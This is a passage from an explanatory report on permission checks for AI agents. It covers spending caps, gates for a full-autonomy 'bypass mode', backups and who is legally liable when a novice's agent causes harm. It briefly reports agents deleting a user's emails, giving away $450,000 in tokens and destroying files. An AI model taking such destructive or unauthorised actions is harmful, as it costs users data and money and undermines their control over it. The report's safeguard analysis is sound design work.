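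The cap should cover total spending over a period, and the payment system should enforce it, because the agent may not follow an instruction to spend less. The maker should also ship the product with a cap already set. If the shop owner usually spends $60 a week through her agent, a weekly cap of $100 would rarely block a purchase and would limit her loss in a bad week to $100. An engineer who needs a $3,000 server could raise the cap for that purchase alone. With a $100 weekly cap, the Codex researcher whose agent gave away $450,000 in tokens would have lost at most $100 that week.

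Delays give people time to notice a mistake. Summer Yue wouldn't have needed to run to her computer if the emails her agent deleted had gone to a recovery folder for 30 days. The agent can keep working during the delay, so it inconveniences an expert little unless she needs the disk space immediately.

Delayed sending is harder to get right because some messages are urgent. If the shop owner checks her phone every two hours, holding an email for one hour gives her a 50% chance of seeing it before it goes out. A two-hour hold would always give her time to see it, but a customer waiting at the shop door needs an answer sooner. The product could send routine replies after a few minutes and hold messages longer if they have attachments or go to new recipients. It should also let her release any message early, since a delay she can't skip would give her another reason to turn the protection off.

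## Should full autonomy require a test, a waiting period or a track record?

If a maker offers bypass mode, the most useful condition for turning it on is a technical one, such as a working backup of every folder the agent can change, because it limits the damage even if the user doesn't know what a command does. Quizzes and declarations of experience let through many of the people a maker wants to keep out. A waiting period can interrupt a hasty decision, but the user may know no more at the end of it.

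### What a gate can check

| Gate | What it checks | Example in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The user has accepted a warning | Claude Code's warning before bypass mode |
| Declared experience | The user claims to be experienced | No known example |
| Quiz | The user can answer questions about the risks | No known example |
| Waiting period | The user still wants the setting later | No known example |
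| Record of past use | The user has a good history with the product | No known example |
| Administrator's consent | Someone responsible for the organisation agrees | Claude Code's automated review in company accounts |
| Technical condition | A mistake would do little harm on this computer | Codex looks for version control, but only to choose which setting to recommend |

According to Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*, Claude Code shows a warning the first time someone starts an interactive session in bypass mode. The program saves the answer if the user accepts and closes if they decline. No warning appears when a user runs a single instruction without starting an interactive session, so someone who pastes such a command from a tutorial may never see it. A maker could require people to type a sentence such as "I have a backup", but this would not prove that the sentence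 was true.

When Anthropic first released automated review, it kept the feature off in the desktop app until a company's administrator turned it on. This requirement depends on the administrator's judgement and motives. Managers in some German factories tolerated disabled safety guards on machines. The shop owner is her own administrator, so she can turn the feature on without anyone else's approval.

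According to Arantic Docs, a third-party guide, Claude Code also ignores any instruction in a project's own files to start in automated review. This prevents a downloaded project from quietly turning off the permission prompts for whoever opens it.

### Declared experience and Robinhood

Options are contracts to buy or sell something, such as shares, at a set price, and they can lose all their value quickly. American brokers must check whether a customer is suited to trading them. The trading app Robinhood left most of this work to software that relied on what customers entered about themselves. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, found that these "option account approval bots" often approved people based on inconsistent or illogical information. Thousands of approved customers either failed Robinhood's own criteria or had warning signs in their accounts.

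In 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest. It was the largest penalty FINRA had ever imposed. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the charges, which also covered misleading information, system failures and unreported complaints. FINRA linked more than $12 million of the restitution to the misleading information and the failures, so the total is a poor measure of how much the bad approvals cost customers. FINRA also didn't say how many people had applied, so the error rate can't be calculated.

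An agent that asked "Are you an experienced developer?" would have the same weakness, because anyone who wants the setting can guess which answer unlocks it. Honest users could also answer wrongly, since someone with hundreds of successful sessions may feel experienced without knowing how to recover a folder.

### What a quiz would achieve

Suppose 800 novices and 200 experts apply for bypass mode, and 30% of the novices and 90% of the experts pass a quiz. (All of these figures are invented.)

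| | Novices | Experts | Novices' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Pass | 240 | 180 | 57% |
| Fail | 560 | 20 | 97% |

Most of the people admitted are still novices, because there were four times as many novices to begin with. Experts would be the majority only if fewer than 22.5% of novices passed. If a second test had the same pass rates and its results were unrelated to the quiz results, 72 novices and 162 experts would pass both, and the novices' share would fall to 31%. But a novice who looked up the quiz answers would probably look up the answers to the second test too.

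The quiz still keeps 70% of the novices out of bypass mode, and might prevent roughly that share of their losses there. It is less likely to teach them anything. Willis cites a study of an Illinois rule that required some borrowers to attend counselling before taking out certain kinds of mortgage. Those mortgages became less common, but according to the study this was because of the hassle rather than better understanding.

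A practical test would be more informative than questions. The product could delete a sample file and ask the user to restore it. A user who succeeded would have shown that they had a way to recover files and could use it, which matters more than knowing the name of a deletion command.

### Android's one-day wait

Google has built a waiting period into Android for people who want to install apps from developers who haven't verified their identity. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, explains that the procedure is for "power users". Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) sets out the steps in the version released in August:

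1. Open the phone's developer options and turn on the setting.
2. Unlock the phone again to prove who is making the change.
3. Confirm that nobody is applying pressure.
4. Restart the phone and wait 24 hours.
5. Return and allow these apps for seven days or indefinitely.

The phone still displays a warning before each installation, with a button to install anyway.

Google designed these steps to stop scammers who stay on the phone with their victims and coach them through the security settings. Restarting ends the call and any remote access, and the day's wait gives the victim time to think or ask for help. None of the steps tests whether the user can recognise a harmful app.

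It is too early to know how well this works. Google scheduled its verification rules to take effect on September 30 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and to reach other regions in 2027. Some users already object. In a poll of more than 7,300 Android Authority readers, 79% thought either that the rules made Android less open or that they went too far, though readers of a site for Android enthusiasts are not typical phone owners.

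Google has made the wait easier on skilled users. They go through it only once, and the permission can carry over to a new phone, according to Android Authority's *Google just gave Android power users a huge sideloading win* (2026). People who install apps from a computer with ADB, a developer tool, can skip the procedure. That exemption is a rough test of skill, although a novice can also paste an ADB command.

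The shop owner is more likely to turn on bypass mode out of impatience than under pressure from a criminal. A one-day wait would make her finish today's tidying with the checks on, and she might not come back for the setting tomorrow. Extra clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings, but those clicks delayed the reward by only seconds, while a one-day wait removes the immediate reward.

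If the user comes back after a one-day waiting period, she won't be any better at reading commands than she was before. The product could make better use of the day by copying her files and then showing her that the copy works.

### Tesla's track record

From 2021 to 2022, Tesla used a driving score to decide who could have Full Self-Driving Beta, software that steered the car under the driver's supervision. *Elon Musk Shares More Details About Tesla's FSD Beta Rollout* (Loveday, 2021) reports that the October 2021 release went only to owners with a perfect score of 100, although some 2,000 people already had earlier versions. *Tesla owners with a safety score of 80 should get the invitation* (Tesmanian and Tesla Oracle) reports that Tesla lowered the requirement the following year, and *Any Tesla Driver Can Now Join Full Self-Driving Beta* (InsideEVs) reports that Tesla removed it.

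| Date | Score required | Owners with access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 100 | About 1,000 newly eligible |
| Until September 2022 | 95 | About 100,000 |
| September 2022 | 80, after at least 100 miles | About 160,000 expected |
| November 2022 | None | Anyone in North America who had bought the option |

Requiring a score of 80 excluded few people. Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* said most drivers could expect at least 80, and according to InsideEVs, new users started at 90. Tesla may have relaxed the requirement because it trusted the software more, though several testers thought recent versions were worse in many ways. It also had customers who had paid as much as $15,000 for a feature they couldn't use. An agent maker that required users to qualify for a popular paid setting would face similar pressure to relax the requirement.

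The score also measured the wrong skill. Tesla first predicted a driver's collisions per million miles (*C*), then converted the prediction to a score. With rounded figures, the original formula was:

*C* = 0.683 × 1.023<sup>*w*</sup> × 1.127<sup>*b*</sup> × 1.020<sup>*t*</sup> × 1.001<sup>*f*</sup> × 1.318<sup>*d*</sup>

Score = 115.4 − 22.5 × *C*

Here *w* is the number of collision warnings per 1,000 kilometres, and *b*, *t* and *f* are the percentages of hard braking, sharp turning and following too closely. The last term, *d*, is 1 if the car shut off Autopilot because the driver had ignored three warnings to pay attention, and 0 otherwise.

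A driver with zero on every measure scores 100. If 3% of the driver's braking is hard, the day's score falls by 6.7 points, while ignoring the three warnings lowers it by only 4.9. Yet the beta required drivers to pay attention while the software drove, and almost everything else in the formula concerns driving by hand. A record of past agent use could fail in the same way. Five hundred sessions without an accident may show that the agent behaved well, but not that the user would have noticed a mistake or could have repaired it.

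People also change their behaviour to improve a score. Teslarati's *Tesla's Safety Score system could result in unsafe driving* describes a test by Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation. To avoid braking hard, the testers coasted through an intersection or failed to stop completely for a pedestrian. autoevolution's *Consumer Reports Concludes Safety Score Beta Can Lead to Dangerous Driving* reports that owners were discussing whether to speed up at yellow lights. Tesla later stopped counting hard braking at yellow lights that the car detected, according to its *Previous Safety Score Versions*.

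Tesla now uses the score for feedback and insurance. The current version, described in Tesla's *Safety Score*, counts miles driven by the software as 100 in a combined score. Someone who scores 80 on their own driving and lets the software drive half their miles gets 90. An agent maker that copied this method would rate people higher the more they relied on the agent.

### A check that asks for facts

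Drug regulators face a similar problem when a company wants to sell a prescription medicine over the counter. Several companies tried this with statins, which lower cholesterol, but regulators worried that people would misjudge whether the drug was safe or necessary for them. The American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024) describes a trial of a web tool that makes the judgement for them. The 1,196 participants entered facts such as their cholesterol, blood pressure and other medicines, and the tool answered "do not use", "ask a doctor" or "OK to use".

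The tool's answer agreed with a clinician's assessment for 90.7% of participants, and the clinician agreed with the outcome during treatment for 98.1%. Participants' LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, fell by an average of 35.5% over six months. But they met a clinician online before they began treatment, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the tool were the only check.

PACE-CME's *Online self-assessment to test eligibility for nonprescription statin therapy* (2022) summarises an earlier study of 500 people, in which agreement was 96.2%. Agreement would have been high even if the tool had turned everyone away, because more than 90% of the participants were ineligible. The paper's figures imply that the tool cleared about 26 people, three of them wrongly, or more than one in ten. These mistakes were fairly mild. Two people had answered a question about family history incorrectly,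 and the third needed a higher dose.

The clinicians in that study used the same web tool as the participants, so the study mainly tested whether ordinary people could enter the facts correctly. They mostly could. Agreement with the clinicians was 96.4% among the 83 participants with limited literacy, about the same as for everyone else.

An agent can collect many of the relevant facts without asking the shop owner, such as whether a folder has a recent backup, whether the backup opens, and whether the folder contains passwords. She doesn't need to understand these questions, and she can't answer them incorrectly.

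### Willis's ways of making a default harder to leave

Willis first asks that people who do nothing stay on the protective default, which wasn't true for new bank customers who had to tick a box. She then examines several ways to stop firms from drawing people away from it. The agent versions below adapt her proposals.

| Willis's proposal | A version for agents |
|---|---|
| Stop firms from rewarding people who leave | No discount for using bypass mode |
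| Charge a fee or demand time and effort | A long form before the setting appears |
| Make people opt out again each time | Bypass mode ends with the task |
| Train and test people | A lesson or quiz |
| Require time in the default | A month of automated review first |
| Explain the costs now and delay the benefit | A list of files at risk today, and bypass mode tomorrow |
| Involve an intermediary | Approval from an administrator or an independent adviser |

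Willis sees four problems with putting barriers in front of people who want to leave a default. Classes and tests are expensive to run. People who leave unwisely have to get through the barrier and then suffer the harm anyway. The barrier may deter the wrong people, since a busy expert may have less patience for a long form than a novice with more time. And firms find ways to make the barrier painless. If a bank had to get consent for each overdraft, it could add a box that customers ticked out of habit at every withdrawal. An agent maker could do the same with a button that renewed bypass mode for each task.

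She also points out that these rules start to restrict choice. Governments like defaults because people can easily opt out. A gate strong enough to keep most novices out works much like a ban for them, and experts who must spend a month in a mode they don't need lose the freedom that justified using a default. Some rules also limit what firms can sell. For example, a ban on perks for customers who accept overdraft fees would probably lead banks to drop the perks for everyone.

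This objection is a good reason to justify a strict gate like any other restriction, by showing that it prevents enough harm. It is weaker against a condition that nearly anyone can meet in a few minutes. Filling in a long form protects nobody, unlike fastening a seat belt, which also takes effort but protects the wearer.

### Objections to gates

Anyone can look up the answers to a quiz or ask an AI model for them. If a tutorial with the answers raised the novices' pass rate from 30% to 80%, the quiz would admit 640 novices and 180 experts, so novices would make up 78% of those admitted, almost the same as their share of applicants. A technical check for a backup is harder to pass this way, because a copied command only works if it creates a backup. A determined user could point the product to a backup of an empty folder, but the product can detect this by comparing the backup with the files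 the agent is about to change.

Usage records create a privacy problem because a maker has to keep a user's history to judge it. A desktop agent's history could include file names, private messages and details of purchases. The maker could store only a few totals, such as how often the user had restored a file, and keep them on the user's computer, but then the user could alter them. A record may also describe the wrong person. Tesla attaches its score to the car, so a careful driver could have earned access for a reckless relative who shared the car. The same problem could arise when a family shares a laptop.

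People can also manipulate public track records. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* describes how people copied other contributors' proposed changes to OpenClaw's code. They wanted to collect badges that counted accepted work, which the project's maintainers had treated as a sign of trustworthiness.

Gates can also exclude capable people who lack credentials. Vincent Koc, OpenClaw's chief architect, says a good proportion of its accepted first-time contributions came from people who weren't developers. A gate that required a programming job would have excluded them, along with the accountant who knows exactly what her script should do. Even the quiz in the example rejects 20 experts. Checking the computer rather than the person avoids most of this unfairness, but a backup may cost money, so a maker that required one would need to offer a free or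 cheap way to make it.

People who dislike a gate can move to an open-source agent without one. OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by late August 2026. Stars are more like bookmarks than a count of users, but they show how many people know about an alternative. OpenClaw's users have complained about tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace, although looser restrictions could lead to security problems.

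Whether a gate backfires depends on how many of the novices it turns away leave for a less safe agent. In the previous section's worked example, a novice loses $20 a session in bypass mode and $2.30 with automated review, so each novice who is turned away and stays is $17.70 better off. Suppose a novice who leaves for an agent with no checks loses $40 a session, $20 more than in bypass mode. The gate would still help novices on average as long as fewer than 47% of those it turned away left. A gate that people can pass the same afternoon should drive away fewer than a month's probation.

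### The person, the environment and the action

A product that relies on a quiz, declaration or usage record judges a person once and applies the result to everything that person does later. But an engineer who keeps all his code in version control may have the only copy of his wedding photos on the same laptop. He should be able to give an agent full autonomy in the code folder but not in the photo folder, and the product can't distinguish the two folders by testing him.

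The maker could make full autonomy depend on the environment by allowing bypass mode only in a disposable container, or in a folder with a working backup that the agent can't change. The engineer with the container would meet this requirement without noticing it. The shop owner would fail at first, and the product would offer to copy her desktop to an external disk or cloud storage. Once the copy was complete, she would pass and be much safer than before.

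The invented costs from earlier allow a rough comparison for the same 800 novices and 200 experts. A backup that recovers 90% of a novice's losses cuts her cost in bypass mode to $2 a session. An expert's cost stays at $5 because that figure already assumes she can repair much of the damage. Anyone who doesn't pass a gate uses automated review, which costs a novice $2.30 and an expert $0.65.

| Rule | People in bypass mode | Average cost per session |
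|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1,000 | $17.00 |
| Quiz | 420 | $7.00 |
| Working backup | 1,000 | $2.60 |
| Working backup, if half of novices' losses are beyond recovery | 1,000 | $9.80 |
| No bypass mode for anyone | 0 | $1.97 |

The backup requirement does much better than the quiz when the main risk is to files, even though it lets every novice through. It does worse when half of the novices' losses come from payments and messages, which a backup can't reverse. Removing bypass mode gives the best result on average, but it takes the setting away from the engineer with the container, for whom it works slightly better than review.

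Backups don't protect against mistaken payments, outgoing messages or changes to who can see a document, so the maker could keep automated review for those actions and let the agent work unchecked on backed-up files. If the reviewer caught 89% of the dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, a novice's cost in the harder case would fall from $11 to about $2.20 a session.

For the shop owner, bypass mode would then apply only to the desktop folder she had backed up, and it would end when the tidying was done. Using her email or her card would still require separate checks. A one-day wait would be most useful if she tried to remove the checks on payments, because a scammer on the phone could coach her through every other condition, including the backup.

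## Who pays when a novice's agent causes harm?

At present the shop owner would probably bear most of the loss if an agent deleted her photos. Customers harmed by the agent would also find it easier to claim against her than against the maker. Her case against the maker is strongest if full autonomy was the default, and weakest if she turned it on after reading a clear warning. Courts have hardly begun to decide such questions for AI agents, so the closest guides are American cases about a school bus, a rented loader and a Tesla.

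### Three routes to compensation

A contract claim depends on what the maker promised. Software companies usually promise consumers little and cap what they owe. OpenAI's American consumer terms of late 2024, for example, limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For someone paying $20 a month, that is at most $240, even if she has lost a year of stock pictures. Courts can refuse to enforce very unfair terms, but they tend to be less willing to do so for businesses than for consumers. The terms don't bind the shop owner's customers, who never agreed to them.

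A negligence claim doesn't require a contract. The shop owner would have to prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. She might argue that a careful maker would have sent deleted files to the Trash. But many American courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

Under strict product liability, she would have to prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless. U.S. courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to go ahead, but other courts have treated software as a service. Product liability also traditionally covers injuries and damaged property rather than lost business, so a deleted customer list may not qualify.

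### Two tests for a defective design

American courts use two main tests for design defects, and both appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

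The first test suits the shop owner fairly well. An ordinary buyer of a file-tidying agent would expect it to put some photos in the wrong folder, but probably not to destroy them. Under the second test, she would need to propose a better design, such as a recovery folder, and would probably need an expert to explain why it was practical.

Who has the burden of proof can matter as much as which legal test applies. According to *The Risks & Benefits of Offering Optional Safety Devices*, a guide by the law firm HunterMaclean, California shifts the burden to the maker under the risk-utility test. Once the injured person presents evidence that the design caused the harm, the maker must prove that the product's benefits outweigh its danger. This would help the shop owner a great deal, because she has only an empty folder as evidence, while the test results are with the maker.

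The maker could argue misuse, but this defence usually fails if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. It could also argue that the novice was partly at fault, for example because she had no backup. Suppose she loses photos worth $10,000 and a jury finds her 67% responsible. In New York she could still recover $3,300. In Florida she would recover nothing, because the state generally bars recovery by people who are more than 50% at fault for their own harm.

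Another defence applies to sophisticated users. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that a maker of air-conditioning equipment didn't have to warn a trained technician of a danger that people in his trade should already know about. An agent's maker could use this argument against a programmer who ran a deletion command without reading it. The argument would be less convincing if the agent misbehaved in a way that programmers had no reason to expect, and it wouldn't work against the shop owner, who has no such training.

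### When a buyer declines a safety device

New York has a special rule for optional safety equipment, which is the closest American law comes to a rule on switching off an agent's checks. *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), a New York Court of Appeals case, concerned a school bus driver who was severely injured in 1988 when a colleague reversed a bus into her in their employer's parking yard. The manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounded whenever a bus reversed, but the employer hadn't bought it.

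Kevin Clifford, the bus company's president, had worked there for more than 30 years and knew about the alarm. He declined it because "it screams", and the yard was in a residential area where neighbours already complained about noise. He told drivers to sound the ordinary horn instead. The court ruled for the manufacturer.

Under the rule from that case, a product isn't defective for lack of an optional safety device if three conditions hold:

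1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the device is available.
2. The product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device in some normal circumstances of use.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without it for the use the buyer has in mind.

The first condition requires actual knowledge. A 2021 New York state court ruling cited an employer's testimony that he "didn't know" he could have bought a reversing alarm for a truck. This testimony was enough to put in doubt whether the rule protected the defendants.

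An engineer who turns on bypass mode in a disposable container is much like Clifford. She knows the agent, knows which checks she is giving up, and can judge the risk better than the maker can, because only she knows what is in the container. The shop owner knows the checks exist, since she has just switched them off, but she doesn't know the product thoroughly and can't weigh the risk, because she has no idea how likely the agent is to delete her photos.

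The second condition would rarely help the shop owner. It requires only that some normal uses are reasonably safe without the device, and the engineer's use of the agent in a container is one. Her argument would depend on the other two conditions. If she won that argument, the maker would lose this special protection, but she would still have to prove that the design was defective.

Switching off an agent's questions also differs from declining to buy an alarm. Clifford made one deliberate decision about a fleet, while the shop owner may click a button mid-job just to stop the questions. A court might doubt that this click is the "well-considered decision" the rule refers to.

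### When someone else chooses for the user

Sometimes one person gives up a protection and someone else faces the danger. Elias Fasolas rented a Bobcat loader, a small earth-moving machine with an open cab, to clear his family's land. A nine-foot tree came through the open front and crushed him. The rental centre hadn't bought an optional kit that included a plastic door, which might have saved him. The kit cost $800 to $1,000, and the loader cost about $22,000.

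The jury awarded $1 million and found that Fasolas was not at fault. It assigned half the responsibility to the rental centre and a quarter each to the manufacturer and the distributor. The state's highest court ordered a new trial for those two companies. Chief Judge DiFiore explained in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019) that the trial judge had told the jury to consider whether the loader was reasonably safe "to be put in the rental market", when the correct question was whether it was reasonably safe for its intended or reasonably foreseeable purpose.

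The court also rejected a lower court's view that the optional-equipment rule can never apply to a sale to a rental company. A rental centre may know its customers and refuse to rent a machine for the wrong job, so it may be able to weigh the risk for them. The court didn't decide whether this rental centre could have done so. Testimony from the centre's employees suggested that they learned about the door only after the accident.

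In her dissent, Judge Rivera argued that it was the renter's knowledge that mattered, because the rental centre didn't control how he used the machine. She described a weekend gardener who gets a five-minute explanation at the shop and is then assumed to understand the machine as well as a skilled contractor.

The same disagreement could arise if an IT consultant installed an agent for the shop owner and left it in bypass mode. Under the majority's approach, the consultant's knowledge could protect the maker if he had asked what she wanted the agent to do and could weigh the risk for that job. Under the dissent's approach, it could do so only if he controlled how she used the agent or she understood the risk herself. The consultant might be liable to her either way. The author of an online guide is much less like a knowledgeable buyer, since he didn't acquire the agent for her and doesn't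 know what is on her laptop.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A recent American verdict shows that a maker can share the blame even when the user plainly ignored the instructions. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot steering. He pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit and taking the car to 62 mph. When he dropped his phone and reached down for it, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

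McGee admitted that he was responsible for driving safely. The owner's manual said Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads and needed a fully attentive driver. But Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane road where he crashed. In the three months he had owned the car, it had shut off Autopilot 23 times because he wasn't paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this but didn't give him more training or significantly restrict his use.

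The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road and the parked SUV but hadn't sounded an alert. An expert for the victims said Tesla could have blocked the steering feature for a week after three forced shut-offs, explained each shut-off to the driver, or limited Autopilot to the roads it was meant for. He pointed out that Cadillac already limited its system to suitable roads.

Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Judge Beth Bloom thought the relevant question was whether it was obviously dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a crash. McGee had thought of it as a "copilot" that would prevent one. Bloom left it to a jury to decide whether Autopilot was defective and whether the defect had helped cause the crash.

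In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and assigned the other 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the victims. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Tesla has to pay $200 million in punitive damages and $42.6 million in compensation. The compensation is Tesla's share of a total of about $129 million.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishment makes no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), which tracks the appeal, listed the case as pending, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December. Lambert's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (2026) reports that Tesla has meanwhile settled another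 lawsuit, over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck.

The evidence about the 23 shut-offs may matter most for agents. An agent's maker may also have records of a user who keeps turning off checks or approving commands that destroy her work. If the maker does nothing, a jury could treat her next mistake as foreseeable. The judge's point about obvious danger applies to agents too. It's obvious that a deleted file may be gone for good, but many people don't know that an agent asked to tidy a desktop may delete the wrong folder.

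The case offers the shop owner only limited comfort, because it involved a death, a clearly physical product, and a company whose chief executive had made bold claims about the product's abilities. Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggested that a jury might more readily blame the designers of a system marketed as autonomous than its flawed users. The victims were also innocent bystanders. In 2023, by contrast, a California jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, who was injured while driving her own Tesla on Autopilot. If the shop owner sues over her own photos, her position is closer to Hsu's.

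### The new EU directive

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Agents released earlier stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification makes them new products. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, so users of some self-installed agents could have nobody to claim against.

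A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to learn and the needs of its intended users. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. According to the directive's introduction, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker that advertised an agent for messy desktops would therefore struggle to rely on terms that tell users to keep backups.

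The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect was likely.

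The shop owner would still get nothing for her photos. The directive covers the destruction of data unless the data is used even partly for professional purposes. Her neighbour could claim for his family pictures, and the maker couldn't exclude that liability in its terms. He might not get much, because the directive mainly compensates material losses such as the cost of recovering the files. Whether he gets anything for the pictures' sentimental value depends on national law. If he could restore them from a backup for free, he would have no loss to claim.

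Member states have until December 9 to write the directive into their own law. If a country is late, people there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and would have to rely on existing national law in the meantime. Countries can also differ on some points, including, within limits, whether a maker is liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time.

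### Autonomy as an excuse

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that other people share the fault.

The law applies to users as well as makers. If the shop owner's agent sent a customer's address to a stranger, neither the owner nor the maker could escape liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own. The customer would still have to prove the rest of the case against either of them.

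### Purchases the user didn't want

Payment law protects people better against thieves than against their own agents. Under American rules for debit cards and bank transfers, a consumer who quickly reports a stolen card generally loses no more than $50. But if she gave the card to someone who then spends more than she allowed, she is liable for all of it until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

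Suppose the neighbour tells his agent to spend up to $60 on printer paper and it spends $600. If banks treat an agent like a person he has trusted with his card, he owes the full $600. The rules were written before such agents existed, so a court might decide otherwise. The shop owner has even less protection, because these rules cover only accounts used mainly for personal or household purposes. Credit cards, including business cards, have a $50 limit on the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use, but it doesn't apply if the person using the card had permission or reasonably appeared to have it.

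Under European rules, liability depends on whether the payer consented to the payment in the form agreed with the bank. If an agent requires a face scan for each purchase, the bank will usually have good evidence of consent, even if the user didn't read the total. The neighbour could often cancel an online order within 14 days under EU consumer law, but the shop owner couldn't if she had bought the paper for her business.

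### The shop owner's three cases

Suppose the agent deletes the shop owner's product photos and emails her customer list to the wrong address. A fraudster uses the list to trick one customer out of $3,000. Who pays depends partly on how the agent came to run with full autonomy and no other checks.

| How the checks came to be off | Her own loss | The customer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| They were off by default | Her best case against the maker, though the contract may cap it | Claims against both her and the maker are plausible |
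| She switched them off past a warning | Weak if the warning was clear and she read it | A stronger claim against her, and possibly one against the maker |
| She followed an online guide | Depends on whether the maker should have expected it and whether she saw a warning | Much the same, with little hope of recovering from the guide's author |

If the checks were off by default, the maker can't say that she chose to give them up, so New York's optional-equipment rule would be hard to apply. She could point to the automated review and sandboxes in rival products as evidence of a reasonable alternative. She might still lose if a court decided that software isn't a product or that the contract limited her claim.

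If she switched the checks off, the wording of the warning matters. She would learn almost nothing about permanent deletion from "The agent may make mistakes." Her case would be much harder if she had been warned that the agent could permanently delete any file on the laptop, and harder still if she had also declined the product's offer to make a backup.

A novice who copied a command from a guide may never have seen the maker's warning. In Florida, people who didn't read a warning usually can't claim that its wording caused their loss, but they can if the maker's failure kept them from reading it. A maker is open to that argument if it shows its warning only in interactive sessions, so that a pasted command skips it. The novice would have a weak claim against the guide's author. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a book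 about wild mushrooms. It held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's contents.

In all three cases, the customer didn't choose the agent, accept its terms or click past a warning, so he has done nothing to reduce his claim. He would probably claim first against the shop owner, because he gave her his details and she let the agent use them. In the EU, data-protection law would let him claim compensation from her unless she proved that she wasn't in any way responsible. If she paid, she could try to recover part of the compensation from the maker.

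He could also sue the maker, but neither American product liability law nor the new EU directive normally covers financial losses like his. If he succeeded and a court divided the fault as the jury did in *Benavides*, the maker would owe $990 and the shop owner $2,010. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, he would get $990 if her shop had gone out of business. Other states would sometimes let him collect the whole $3,000 from the maker.

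She could therefore lose her photos, owe her customer money and still have an uncertain claim against the maker.

### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent accidents, and society spends less in total on accidents and their prevention. He and Jon Hirschoff later asked who is best placed to weigh the costs and benefits and act on the answer. Judge Rivera relied on that version in her *Fasolas* dissent.

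Suppose, using invented figures, that each novice has a 1% chance each year of losing files worth $1,000, an expected loss of $10. The maker could prevent the loss with a recovery folder that costs $1 per user, while a novice would need to spend $60 worth of time setting up a backup. If novices bear the loss, they won't spend $60 to save $10, and the maker has little reason to spend $1 unless buyers notice the difference between products. If the maker bears the loss, it builds the folder and saves $9 per user.

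The answer is different for the engineer with the container. Using the container takes her almost no effort, and the maker can't know what she keeps in it. If she then connects it to her company's live database and turns off every check, she could have prevented the damage more easily than anyone else. A rule based on this argument would put the loss on the maker for harm that an easily provided default would have stopped, and on skilled users for risks that only they could see. *Scarangella* draws a similar line based on what the buyer knew.

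The argument is harder to apply when both sides can take precautions. If the maker paid for every lost file, some users would stop making backups. Shared-fault rules discourage this by reducing those users' compensation, but they can reduce a novice's compensation too much, because a jury may blame the shop owner for not taking a precaution she had never heard of.

Opponents of wider manufacturer liability say it raises prices and keeps useful products from people who need them. In *Fasolas*, the majority worried that a manufacturer would have to supply every safety device for all 150 of the loader's attachments. That could make the machine too expensive for the occasional user, who benefits most from renting one. The dissent answered that the case was about a single door, which would have added about 4% to the price.

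The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups in Tesla's appeal, argues that the verdict punished Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding several more, and that companies will respond by leaving out new features altogether. Some extra protections also create risks. A car that brakes for more roadside hazards may brake for ones that aren't there, and the car behind may hit it.

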